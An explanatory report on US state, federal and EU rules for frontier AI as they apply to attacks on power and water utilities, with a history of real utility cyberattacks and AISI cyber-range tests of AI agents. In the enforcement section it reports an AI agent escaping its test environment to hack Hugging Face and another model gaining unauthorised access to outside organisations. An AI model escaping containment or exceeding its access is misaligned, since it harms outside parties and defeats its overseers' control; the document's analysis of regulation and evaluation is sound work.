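Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers. She signed the resulting amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reported that the amendment replaced much of the act with text similar to California's. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a comparison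 by the law firm Morrison Foerster, found that the two states now use the same definition of catastrophic risk.

The amending text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, defines catastrophic harm with the same thresholds, routes to harm and exclusions as SB 53, and the definition does not mention critical infrastructure. New York gives developers less time than SB 53 does to report an incident, however. They have 72 hours from deciding that one has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

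New York's act preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person, organisation or factor may be responsible for the harm. After an attack on a utility, a developer could point to the attacker, but also to a water company that had left a default password on its pump controls.

Illinois followed in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) counts it as the third state to adopt the same basic model. The definition of catastrophic risk in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) again matches California's and does not mention infrastructure. The penalties and the 72-hour deadline resemble New York's.

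The main addition is an annual independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the audit requirement starts in January 2028, a year after the law takes effect. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The developer must publish the audit report, with any redactions the law allows.

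An auditor could find that a company skipped a test it had promised in its framework. But the audit checks compliance with the law, so an auditor could not fault a company for ignoring a danger the law does not cover. The law would usually not cover AI help with a human-led attack on a power station.

Illinois and New York provide more opportunity to revisit the definition than California does. The new AI office in New York's Department of Financial Services must include any recommended updates to the act in its yearly reports from 2028. The Illinois emergency management agency must do the same from 2029. Either body could propose restoring assistance with cyberattacks or adding a clause on infrastructure.

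The shared wording could have effects beyond the three states. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market, with only about 20% of the population (Capitol News Illinois, 2026). A large developer would have little reason to write a separate safety framework for customers elsewhere. That makes the states' definition close to a national standard, including its omission of attacks in which a human uses a model's help.

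### Federal bills that name infrastructure

On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that does name infrastructure. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would have the Energy Department test advanced AI systems for the likelihood of an "adverse AI incident", which would include "a threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure", loss of control, deception by an AI system and the risk of an enemy turning AI into a weapon.

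The bill is much broader than the state laws because it sets no minimum for deaths or dollar damage. An incident only has to relate to an AI system, so it could involve a person attacking with a model's help, a model attacking alone, or a utility's own AI making a dangerous mistake. Attempts count too. But the bill uses the federal definition of critical infrastructure, so a threat to a single town's waterworks might not count.

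| Law or bill | Harm required | Role of the AI | Names critical infrastructure? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss, from one incident | Expert-level help with weapons; cyberattack or listed crime without meaningful human oversight; evasion of control | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
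| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | No | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | No | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per later violation |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (not law when introduced in 2025) | None; a threat is enough | Any incident "relating to" an AI system that falls into a listed category | Yes, using the federal definition | At least $1 million per day |

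The bill's definition can be broad because the government would use it to measure threats to infrastructure, and the bill would not make developers liable for causing them. Developers would have to take part in the testing programme and hand over code, training data or model weights on request, and they could not release an advanced system until they had done so. A bad test result would not by itself block the release, but the department would have to use the results to recommend permanent rules to Congress within 360 days of the law's enactment.

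Blumenthal said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that a federal body would scrutinise models "for threats to infrastructure, labor markets, and civil liberties". Such tests could supply evidence that was largely missing from the debate over SB 1047. They would be most useful for power and water if the department tested separately whether a model helps someone break into a utility's network and whether it helps them cause physical damage.

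The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a U.S. House of Representatives bill in a text dated June 23, 2026, comes closer to the idea of uplift. It lists capabilities that could "materially enable or accelerate" offensive cyber operations against targets including "industrial systems, or critical infrastructure". That wording covers both a novice who could not otherwise have attacked and an expert who now works faster. Because the bill names industrial systems separately, it may cover plants too small to count as critical infrastructure, although it still requires that the capability could pose serious risks to national security or public safety.

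The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dated July 22, borrows more from the states. It has the same exclusions for lawful federal activity and for software to which the model contributed little. But its list of critical safety incidents includes loss of control of a model, without requiring a death or injury. Losing control of an agent that then damaged a pumping station would therefore count as a critical safety incident even if no one was hurt.

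When Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed his state's law on July 6, 2026, he said Congress and the president had "so far been unwilling" to pass similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported. The Trump administration has sought a comprehensive federal law to replace differing state laws. Each state's frontier AI law lets a developer meet its incident-reporting duties by following a federal standard that the state has accepted as equivalent or stricter, but Illinois will accept only a standard that also requires independent audits. California and Illinois have barred their cities and counties from regulating frontier models, so a city there that runs its own waterworks cannot pass its own law regulating those models.

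## How European rules treat disruption of critical infrastructure

The American state laws cover attacks on utilities only through general thresholds for deaths and property damage. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, refers to critical infrastructure directly in three kinds of provision:

- rules on AI that a utility uses to keep its own plant safe;
- duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage systemic risk, meaning large-scale risks specific to those models;
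- duties to report serious incidents, which include "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure.

The duties on developers and the reporting rules can apply when an outsider uses a model to attack a utility. The rules that explicitly mention water and electricity cannot apply to such an attack, because they cover the utility's own AI.

### AI inside the utility

Annex III of the Act (reproduced by Springlex, 2024) classes AI as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in the supply of "water, gas, heating or electricity". Companies that sell high-risk AI have to show that it meets a set of requirements. The reason for the classification, according to one of the Act's introductory notes, or recitals (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*), is that a failure could endanger life and health on a large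 scale and disrupt ordinary social and economic activity.

The high-risk rules are meant to prevent failures in a utility's own AI. If a water company buys an AI system to monitor pressure in its pipes, the supplier has to make sure the system works reliably. The rules do not apply to a general-purpose chatbot that a saboteur asks how to burst the same pipes, because the chatbot is not being used as a safety component. The Elcano Royal Institute's study *Risk without borders* found that the Act covers malicious use unevenly.

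Even within a utility, the class covers fairly few AI systems. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, includes an AI pressure sensor for drinking water and a system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water. It excludes AI that forecasts electricity demand or grid imbalances, even though the Commission accepts that a malfunction in imbalance forecasting can affect the grid's stability. AI that monitors a grid's communication networks for intruders is also outside the class, so these rules do not cover a tool that a utility might rely on to detect an attack.

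Some of the examples are hard to tell apart. AI that detects anomalies in a grid's operating data is high-risk if it supports decisions such as shutdowns, but not if it merely gives a human operator more to consider. A supplier could reasonably describe the same product either way.

In July 2026 the EU further narrowed the class of AI systems it treats as high-risk and postponed the rules for them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments, explains that AI has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for automation or better performance do not qualify. A company that sells an AI pump controller purely as an automation tool could therefore argue that the high-risk rules don't cover it.

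The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, days before the high-risk rules for infrastructure were due to apply. Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* gives their new start date as December 2, 2027. The date for high-risk AI built into regulated products is August 2, 2028.

### What developers of the most capable models must assess

The duties on general-purpose models are more relevant to sabotage, and the EU did not postpone them. The European Commission's *Article 3* gives the Act's definition of systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread "at scale across the value chain". The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss.

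Recital 110 of the EU AI Act lists "disruptions of critical sectors" among its examples of systemic risk (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 110*). It also mentions offensive cyber capabilities, such as help with finding and exploiting software flaws, and separately mentions models that use tools and their capacity to "control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure" (European Commission, *Recital 110*). These capabilities roughly match the two stages of an attack on a utility, which are breaking into its computer systems and then interfering with its equipment. A recital helps to interpret the law but creates no duty by itself.

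The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, sets out the details in a voluntary code that developers can follow to show compliance. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) names four risks that every signatory must examine: "cyber offence"; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

The Code defines cyber offence as the risk that a model enables "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including on critical infrastructure. A model can enable such attacks by making it significantly easier for malicious people to start attacking, or by significantly increasing the impact they can have. Unlike California's SB 53, the Code therefore covers attacks that a human leads throughout with an AI model's help.

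The definition covers only "large-scale sophisticated" attacks, which excludes an attack on one small waterworks that never changed its default password. A developer would find it harder to dismiss the risk from a model that let many novices attack hundreds of such waterworks, because the Code mentions "attack scaling".

A developer that signs the Code has to work through several steps before it puts a model on the market:

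- write scenarios for how the harm could come about;
- gather outside information, such as records of past incidents;
- test the model and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be;
- decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for errors and for later improvements in the model.

The Code suggests simulations and human uplift studies, among other tests. Testers should draw out at least as much capability from the model as a relevant attacker could, and should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to or safer than a model already judged safe, or the developer has looked for such evaluators and found none.

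If the risk is unacceptable, the developer may not proceed until it has dealt with the risk. SB 53 has no equivalent rule. However, the developer sets its own measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and justifies them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

The Code does not specifically require tests on industrial control equipment. A company might test whether its model can break into an office network and learn little about whether it could help cause a blackout. The AI Office would have some grounds for objecting, because the Code requires tests whose results hold outside the laboratory and lists "capabilities to control physical systems" among the possible sources of risk. A developer whose scenarios include an attack on a grid would struggle to justify testing only the break-in.

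### How quickly developers must report an incident

Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to the death of even one person, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The Code sets separate deadlines for the initial report. The examples in this table are hypothetical.

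| Result of the model's involvement | Deadline | Example at a utility |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | An attacker destroys transformers that supply a city |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | An intruder takes over a control network but changes nothing |
| Death | 10 days | Contaminated water kills a customer |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | A burst main floods a street of houses |

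Infrastructure disruption has the shortest reporting deadline, eight days shorter than the one for a death, perhaps because other utilities may have the same weakness and need a warning. The Code also helps utilities by adding a category for cybersecurity breaches, which Article 3 does not list as a separate outcome. A developer may therefore have to report a serious intrusion before it causes any damage.

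Suppliers of high-risk AI have similar deadlines under another article of the Act. RSM, an accounting and consulting firm, lists a standard deadline of 15 days, with 10 days for a possible death and 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure. The two-day deadline also applies to widespread violations of fundamental rights.

Under the Code, the reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, which could be long after the outage begins. The utility knows about the outage at once but may not know that the attacker used AI. The developer may have the attacker's conversations on its servers without connecting them to the outage, and would not have them at all if the attacker ran an open-weight model on his own computer. To reduce this delay, the Code has developers check police reports, news and other sources, and requires a report as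 soon as they suspect a link "with reasonable likelihood".

The initial report describes the harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the developer's response. Developers can submit a root cause analysis later. They update unresolved cases at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving them.

These deadlines come from the Code, so a developer that hasn't signed it has less precise instructions. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115* reproduces the Act's explanation that a provider should report relevant information "without undue delay" if its model's development or use causes a serious incident. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety chapter, the one relevant to attacks on utilities,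 and Meta did not sign the Code.

It is also somewhat unclear how the definition applies to a model that only advised an attacker. The definition refers to an incident of an AI "system", but the developer supplies a model that may be part of many systems. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, an academic critique, calls this mismatch a contradiction in the Act. However, the word "indirectly" and Recital 115's reference to the "use of the model" both favour a wide reading.

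The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents also supports a broad interpretation. RSM explains that it treats an AI output that nudges a person towards a harmful decision as part of the cause. However, Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that the draft covers only high-risk AI, not the separate duty on developers of general-purpose models. Those developers can still borrow the draft's reasoning.

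### What "serious and irreversible" may leave out

A disruption falls in the infrastructure category only if it is both serious and irreversible, and Article 3 defines neither word. Power is usually restored after a blackout, so if an attacker cut power to a million people for two days, the developer could argue that the disruption was serious but reversible. On that reading, the category would cover little besides attacks that destroy equipment or make a water source unusable, and the shortest deadline would rarely apply.

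The disruption could also count as irreversible because the utility can restore service but can't undo the two days without power. On that wider reading, however, every past outage would be irreversible, and the word would add nothing to the definition.

The Code's description of systemic risks includes, as one feature, harm that takes "extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate" or is "permanently irreversible". The loss of large transformers that take many months to replace would fit the first phrase. But because the Code lists permanent irreversibility separately, its wording suggests that "irreversible" means more than "very hard to repair".

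For signatories, the other categories fill much of the gap. If a serious cyberattack involving a model caused the two-day blackout, the model's developer would have to report it within five days, even if the disruption was reversible. A death would also require a report. The gap is wider when there was no breach. If a utility's own AI agent mistakenly shut down its pumps for a day, with no injuries or serious damage, the model's developer might not have to report anything.

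### Defining the harm by event or by losses

Defining the harm by type of event makes it quicker to identify. A utility can see within hours that someone has destroyed its transformers, but it may take months to work out how many deaths an outage caused or what it cost. Nobody has to show that 50 people were hurt or that losses passed $1 billion, so an attack on a small town could qualify before the casualties and losses are known. This suits a reporting rule, because an unnecessary report does limited harm, while a late warning may leave other utilities exposed.

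Thresholds based on deaths or dollar losses apply whatever the target and whether or not the outage is reversible. If an attack causes a long but fully repairable blackout with enormous losses, it can qualify as a catastrophe under a loss threshold but might not under the European infrastructure category. Such thresholds also exclude minor events, which matters more when a law determines which dangers a company must study in advance.

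The European list of serious incidents also counts deaths and harm to property, with much lower thresholds than SB 53, so the contrast between counting events and counting losses is not quite one between Europe and America. The European rules on systemic risk are the closest equivalent to SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, because both determine what a developer must assess before anything has gone wrong. The largest difference between them is that the Code includes help to human attackers, and that difference does not depend on whether a law counts events or losses.

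### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself and order corrective measures. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, 3% is €300 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California.

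The Commission used its new powers within weeks. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first formal requests for information to August 29, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24. One set of requests covered model security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models in use. Another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data.

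On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with particular incidents. A recall would do little about copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The Commission is also building secure environments to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These tests could provide independent evidence on attacks against utilities if they cover industrial controls.

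In October, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information on security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The AI Office had judged that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, links the requests to two incidents from the summer. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

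Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. Article 3 may be an obstacle because it excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" from its definition of a general-purpose model. A company could rely on that exclusion only if the model was still unreleased. But Recital 115 refers to incidents caused by a model's "development", and signatories to the Code have agreed to manage risks before release as well as after. If the exclusion applies, the Act might not require a developer to report an unreleased agent that escaped from a test and disabled a power station.

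## What cyberattacks on utilities have done so far

Attackers have broken into many power and water utilities and caused several outages, with no documented help from AI. Most of the outages ended within hours because staff could run the equipment by hand. These attacks are the baseline for judging how much AI helps attackers.

### Attacks on power grids

On December 23, 2015, about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian power companies lost electricity. US government investigators who later went to Ukraine found that attackers had taken remote control of operators' computers and opened breakers at the substations. The attackers had entered the companies' office networks months earlier. Crews restored power within about six hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. But the attackers had also wiped computers and disabled devices that pass commands to the substations,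 so the companies were still running parts of their power grids manually more than two months later.

In 2020 the US Justice Department charged officers of Russian military intelligence over this attack and another a year later. Security companies call their group Sandworm. In December 2016 it attacked a single transmission substation and cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. This time malware, which the security company ESET named Industroyer, sent the commands to the breakers automatically. The industrial security company Dragos later concluded that Sandworm had also tried to disable protective relays, so that equipment might be damaged when engineers restored power. That part failed because Sandworm made mistakes, so a state's own specialists, on their second attempt, opened breakers but caused no lasting damage.

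In April 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's computer emergency team and ESET reported that they had stopped a new version of Industroyer before it cut any power. Sandworm succeeded in causing an outage that October, during a wave of Russian missile strikes. The security firm Mandiant found that the group had opened a substation's breakers using SCADA software already installed there, but it did not publish how many customers lost power or for how long. It estimated that Sandworm might have needed as little as two months to develop the industrial part of the attack, which suggests that experts were getting faster without AI.

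On December 29, 2025, attackers in Poland struck at least 30 small wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million people. According to Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, they damaged control devices where the farms connect to the grid, some beyond repair. Operators lost remote contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. At the heating plant, security software blocked an attempt to wipe the computers, and nobody lost heat. CERT Polska linked the attack to one Russian group, while ESET and Dragos thought Sandworm was more likely responsible.

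A longer disruption may have happened in Britain in July 2026. Newsbomb's *Ιρανικές κυβερνοεπιθέσεις κατά κρίσιμων υποδομών των ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of an NBC report, describes a cyberattack that put a power station out of action for four days, and quotes a Western official as saying that Iran was the suspect. The account doesn't explain how the attackers did it or mention a blackout. The attack need not have caused one, because other power stations can usually make up for the lost supply.

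### Water systems before July 2026

Attackers have needed much less skill to interfere with water utilities. In November 2023, attackers took over a controller near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, at a station that pumps water to two townships. Hammer's essay *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, based largely on federal documents, recounts that the controller was connected to the internet and still had its default password. The attackers displayed a message on its screen, and operators took it offline and ran the station by hand.

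A group called CyberAv3ngers, which US agencies link to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, claimed the attack. The station used Israeli-made controllers, and the group targeted the same make in several countries, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The group compromised at least 75 of these controllers, including 34 at American water and wastewater systems. The physical effects were small, although Irish newspapers reported at the time that about 180 homes on one rural water scheme had lost water for two days.

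In January 2024, a group calling itself the Cyber Army of Russia Reborn guessed the password to a control screen in Muleshoe, Texas, and a water tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes. The town disconnected the system and switched to manual operation. Hammer notes that Mandiant has linked the group to Sandworm.

Neither attack endangered anyone's drinking water. An Iranian attack on Israel in April 2020 was more threatening because the attackers tried to raise chlorine levels, according to *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. Nobody reported any poisoning.

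The Chinese state group Volt Typhoon has caused no known outage. In February 2024 US agencies reported that the group had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years, and said they believed it was preparing to disrupt services in a crisis or war. In one case the group had obtained stored connection details for water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. Dragos found that it had spent more than 300 days in the network of a small Massachusetts power and water utility, where it collected information on operating procedures and the grid's layout. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026) describes the hack of a water system in Guam, detected in late 2022, that US intelligence agencies traced to China.

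In Assante and Lee's terms, Volt Typhoon was carrying out the first stage and gathering what it would need for the second. Investigators have removed it from some networks but can't be sure they have found every foothold.

### The July 2026 attacks on water systems

On July 26 and 27, 2026, attackers interfered with control equipment at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. In Braham, a city of about 1,700 people, they shut down the controls for the well and treatment plant. The city could supply only the water left in its tower and asked residents to use less, according to WTOP News' *Cyberattacks on Minnesota water systems investigated as officials warn about Iranian hackers* (2026). McLaughlin (2026) reported in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* that workers took manual control of the pump and had water flowing again within a couple of hours.

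Most of the other places had less disruption. Plymouth, with about 80,000 residents, lost communication with its water equipment until Tuesday afternoon, but crews kept the system running and water levels stayed normal. Maple Plain declared a state of emergency, though it told Help Net Security that neither water nor wastewater service had stopped (*Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities*). FOX 9's *Cyberattack targets 30+ water systems in Minnesota* explains that state officials called a system "impacted" if investigators had found malicious activity in its technology, so the count of 30 includes systems that had no outage.

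The attackers used a simple method. They found controllers that utilities had left reachable from the internet, then changed passwords and network settings so that operators could no longer see or command the equipment. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a July 30 alert, lists loss of pressure and flooding among the effects. The harm to each utility depended partly on whether the controller ran equipment or only monitored it, and on whether staff could switch to manual operation.

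According to the alert, at least one organisation also found that someone had altered the programs on its controllers at several sites. This is more worrying than the lockouts because altering a program can change how a pump or valve behaves, whereas changing a password only shuts the operator out. The FBI and EPA did not describe what the altered programs would have done, so this may have been attempted sabotage or mere vandalism.

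Reports from other states soon followed. The most serious came from Clayton County, near Atlanta, where pump stations failed during the night. The county's water authority, which has 300,000 customers, told people to boil their water after pressure dropped, but it restored service within hours, according to CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*. A spokeswoman later said the attack had affected the authority's PLCs, according to WSB-TV's *Attacks on water supply*. Columbus, also in Georgia, detected an intrusion that did not affect its drinking water. Michigan reported attacks on nine systems, all of which were operating safely, according to AP's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026).

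The number of utilities the attackers reached is uncertain. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran's Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) reports that CSIS counted 55 attacks in nine states, including 36 in Minnesota. The federal cybersecurity agency CISA later said attackers had targeted more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems in July, according to Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*. Other reports put the number of affected states at 12 or more. The counts differ partly because "targeted" can include attacks that achieved nothing. In CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*, an industry expert said no federal rule requires utilities to report hacks, so some utilities may not have reported theirs.

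The sources agree more about severity. CSIS rated the Clayton County attack as medium and every other one as medium-low or low. CISA (2026) mentioned boil-water notices and "sustained manual operations", but no confirmed contamination. Utilities issue a boil-water notice when a drop in pressure might let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes, so a notice doesn't mean anyone has found contaminated water. eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* reported that no widespread contamination had been confirmed by late August.

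Rob Lee, who runs Dragos, told McLaughlin that he couldn't recall another time when attackers hit "this many targets at once with operational impact". The campaign may have spread so widely partly because, according to the FBI's alert, outside contractors had set up similar networks for several of the victims, so a method that worked on one customer could work on the next. CISA warned that even well-run utilities might have cellular modems that a contractor had installed and nobody had recorded.

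Many utilities were slow to fix the problem. The security company Securin found 791 controllers of one affected model still reachable online on November 17, according to TechRadar's *We need to stop confusing compliance with security*.

### Who was responsible, and whether AI helped

Iran is the main suspect in the Minnesota attacks. The United States and Israel had been at war with it since February, and in April federal agencies warned that Iranian-affiliated hackers were disrupting control equipment at American water systems (EPA, 2026). The agencies updated the warning four days before the attacks. The security company Tenable suspected CyberAv3ngers because targeting small utilities fitted the group's earlier behaviour.

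The US government has not formally blamed anyone. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that intelligence officials thought Iran was likely behind the Minnesota attacks but had not reached a firm conclusion. President Trump publicly dismissed the idea, saying Tehran had "more serious problems", according to Mundo Now's *Iran Cyberattack Attempts Target U.S. Energy and Telecom Systems* (2026). Minnesota's investigators had not established that the same culprit was behind every incident.

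Sources also disagree about whether CyberAv3ngers claimed the attacks. McLaughlin wrote on August 12 that it had not, while the CSIS commentary quotes a statement from the group taking responsibility. A claim would not prove much. According to a Register article that SoylentNews (2026) reposted, the group spent its first two years announcing attacks on Israel that turned out to be invented.

No investigator has reported that AI played any part in the July attacks, and neither the FBI and EPA alert nor the CISA alert mentions it. An FBI official, asked about the water attacks at a conference, said that criminals' use of AI was "happening now", but the bureau later said he had not been referring directly to those attacks, according to *FBI working with private sector and US allies* (Combs, 2026). In FOX 9's *MN water system cyberattacks*, a local security expert said that attackers now use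 AI to find ways in that were once harder to discover, but he was describing a general trend and offered no evidence about Minnesota.

Investigators could easily have missed an attacker's use of AI, because it leaves no trace on a compromised controller. OpenAI reported in 2024 that members of CyberAv3ngers had used ChatGPT, but a model could have added little to the July attacks. The attackers needed a list of exposed devices and a way to make the same few changes to each, which an ordinary script can do. CSIS describes the techniques as basic and the defences as extremely weak. If a model helped, it probably saved the attackers some time rather than giving them a new ability.

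### What a much larger attack might cost

The losses that worry lawmakers are estimates for attacks that have never happened. Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge published the best-known estimate, *Business Blackout*, in 2015. In their scenario, malware damages 50 generators in the north-eastern United States and leaves 93 million people without power. Some areas recover within a day, while others wait weeks. The cost to the American economy is $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version.

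These totals depend mostly on three assumptions: how many people lose power, for how long, and how much business customers lose as a result. The physical damage matters mainly because it prolongs the blackout. If the attackers had only opened breakers, as Sandworm did in Ukraine, most of the loss would disappear. Lloyd's called the scenario improbable but technologically possible. In a 2007 test, Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a diesel generator by sending it malicious commands, which showed that this kind of attack can work. Doing the same to 50 generators at different plants at about the same time would be much harder.

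A threat model posted on the forum LessWrong describes a grid attack costing more than $100 billion. Lloyd's basic scenario works out to about $2,600 per person affected, so a $100 billion loss would require a similar blackout affecting about 38 million people. A smaller blackout could cost as much if it lasted longer. The 2015 attack in Ukraine cut off 225,000 customers for a few hours.

The Value of Water Campaign, an American group that promotes investment in the water sector, estimated in 2017 that $43.5 billion of sales would be at risk if every water system in the country failed for one day. These systems are mostly unconnected to each other, so an attacker would have to disable them one by one, whereas a blackout can spread through a grid.

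The national figure, about $134 per person per day, gives a rough idea of the cost of smaller outages. A full day without water would cost Braham about $230,000 and Clayton County about $40 million. The real outages were much shorter, and Clayton County lost pressure, not its whole supply. This method probably understates the harm where a hospital or fire brigade runs out of water, but it also counts sales that shops might make the next day.

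Both kinds of estimate can help a government or an insurer decide how much to prepare for. Neither includes the probability that an attacker could cause the disaster, which is the only thing an AI model's uplift would affect.

### Difficulty or restraint

Hammer writes that no cyberattack has ever blacked out the American grid or delivered contaminated water to an American tap. This may be because severe sabotage is very hard, or because the states best able to do it have chosen not to.

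Russia's record in Ukraine is good evidence that it is hard to do lasting damage to a power grid with cyberattacks. Russia has bombed Ukrainian power stations for years, so concern for civilians is unlikely to be restraining its hackers. Yet the known cyberattacks caused only short outages, and the one apparent attempt to damage equipment failed. When Russia wanted lasting damage, it used missiles. Sandworm may have kept its best methods in reserve, though that seems unlikely during a full-scale war.

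China's behaviour is better evidence of restraint. Volt Typhoon spent years inside American networks without switching anything off, which makes sense if it is saving its access for a conflict over Taiwan. An attack in peacetime would reveal its access and invite retaliation. But nobody outside the Chinese government knows whether the group could do more than cause brief outages like those in Ukraine.

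Analysts disagree about what Iran's July attacks show, according to Small Wars Journal. Some think Iran was sending a warning and could have done worse, while others think the attacks were about the limit of its abilities. In June 2026 an Iran-aligned group called Handala said it had broken into Californian water utilities and chosen not to disrupt them. The Free Press Journal's *Iran-Linked Hackers Claim Breach of California Water Systems* reports that the group published screenshots of operational dashboards along with billing records and login data. Handala may have held back, but it would have every reason to claim the same if it could only view the dashboards.

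The CSIS commentary argues that Iran wanted quick attacks that would frighten Americans, and that careful sabotage can take years to prepare. On that view, Iran was neither holding back a devastating attack nor showing the most it could ever do. This reading seems the most plausible because the attackers went after whatever was exposed. Mundo Now, citing NBC, reports that later Iranian attempts on American energy and telecommunications systems are not believed to have disrupted anything, which also fits this reading.

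The lack of a disaster so far puts only a loose limit on the risk. If the chance of a devastating attack were 10% a year, there would still be about a 35% chance of going ten years without one. The past is also a weaker guide if attackers' tools or motives have changed.

If sabotage is rare because it is hard, a model that supplies the missing engineering skill could make it more common. If it is rare because capable states hold back, giving those states a better model may change little, since they could already attack and have reasons not to. The greater danger would then come from groups with no territory to defend and little fear of retaliation. Those groups would still need to get from changing a password to damaging a plant, a step that even Sandworm has struggled with.

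## Simulated attacks by AI agents on test networks

Investigators often can't tell whether a real attacker used AI, but researchers running a simulated attack can record everything the model does. One of the few public tests of this kind on industrial equipment is "Cooling Tower", a seven-step simulation from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. No model had completed it by April 2026, but in May a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in three of ten attempts.

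In these tests the model works as an agent, running commands on a computer, reading the output and choosing what to do next without human help. The tests are therefore better evidence of how well a model can carry out an attack alone than of how much it would help a novice or an expert.

### How a cyber range measures an agent

AISI's simplest exercises each test a single skill, such as finding and exploiting one flaw to retrieve hidden data. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It still failed Cooling Tower, which required it to link several skills.

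Cooling Tower is a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which researchers can practise and measure attacks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI's experts build flaws into the network and chain them so that each step makes the next one possible. The chain begins after the intruder has gained access to the network.

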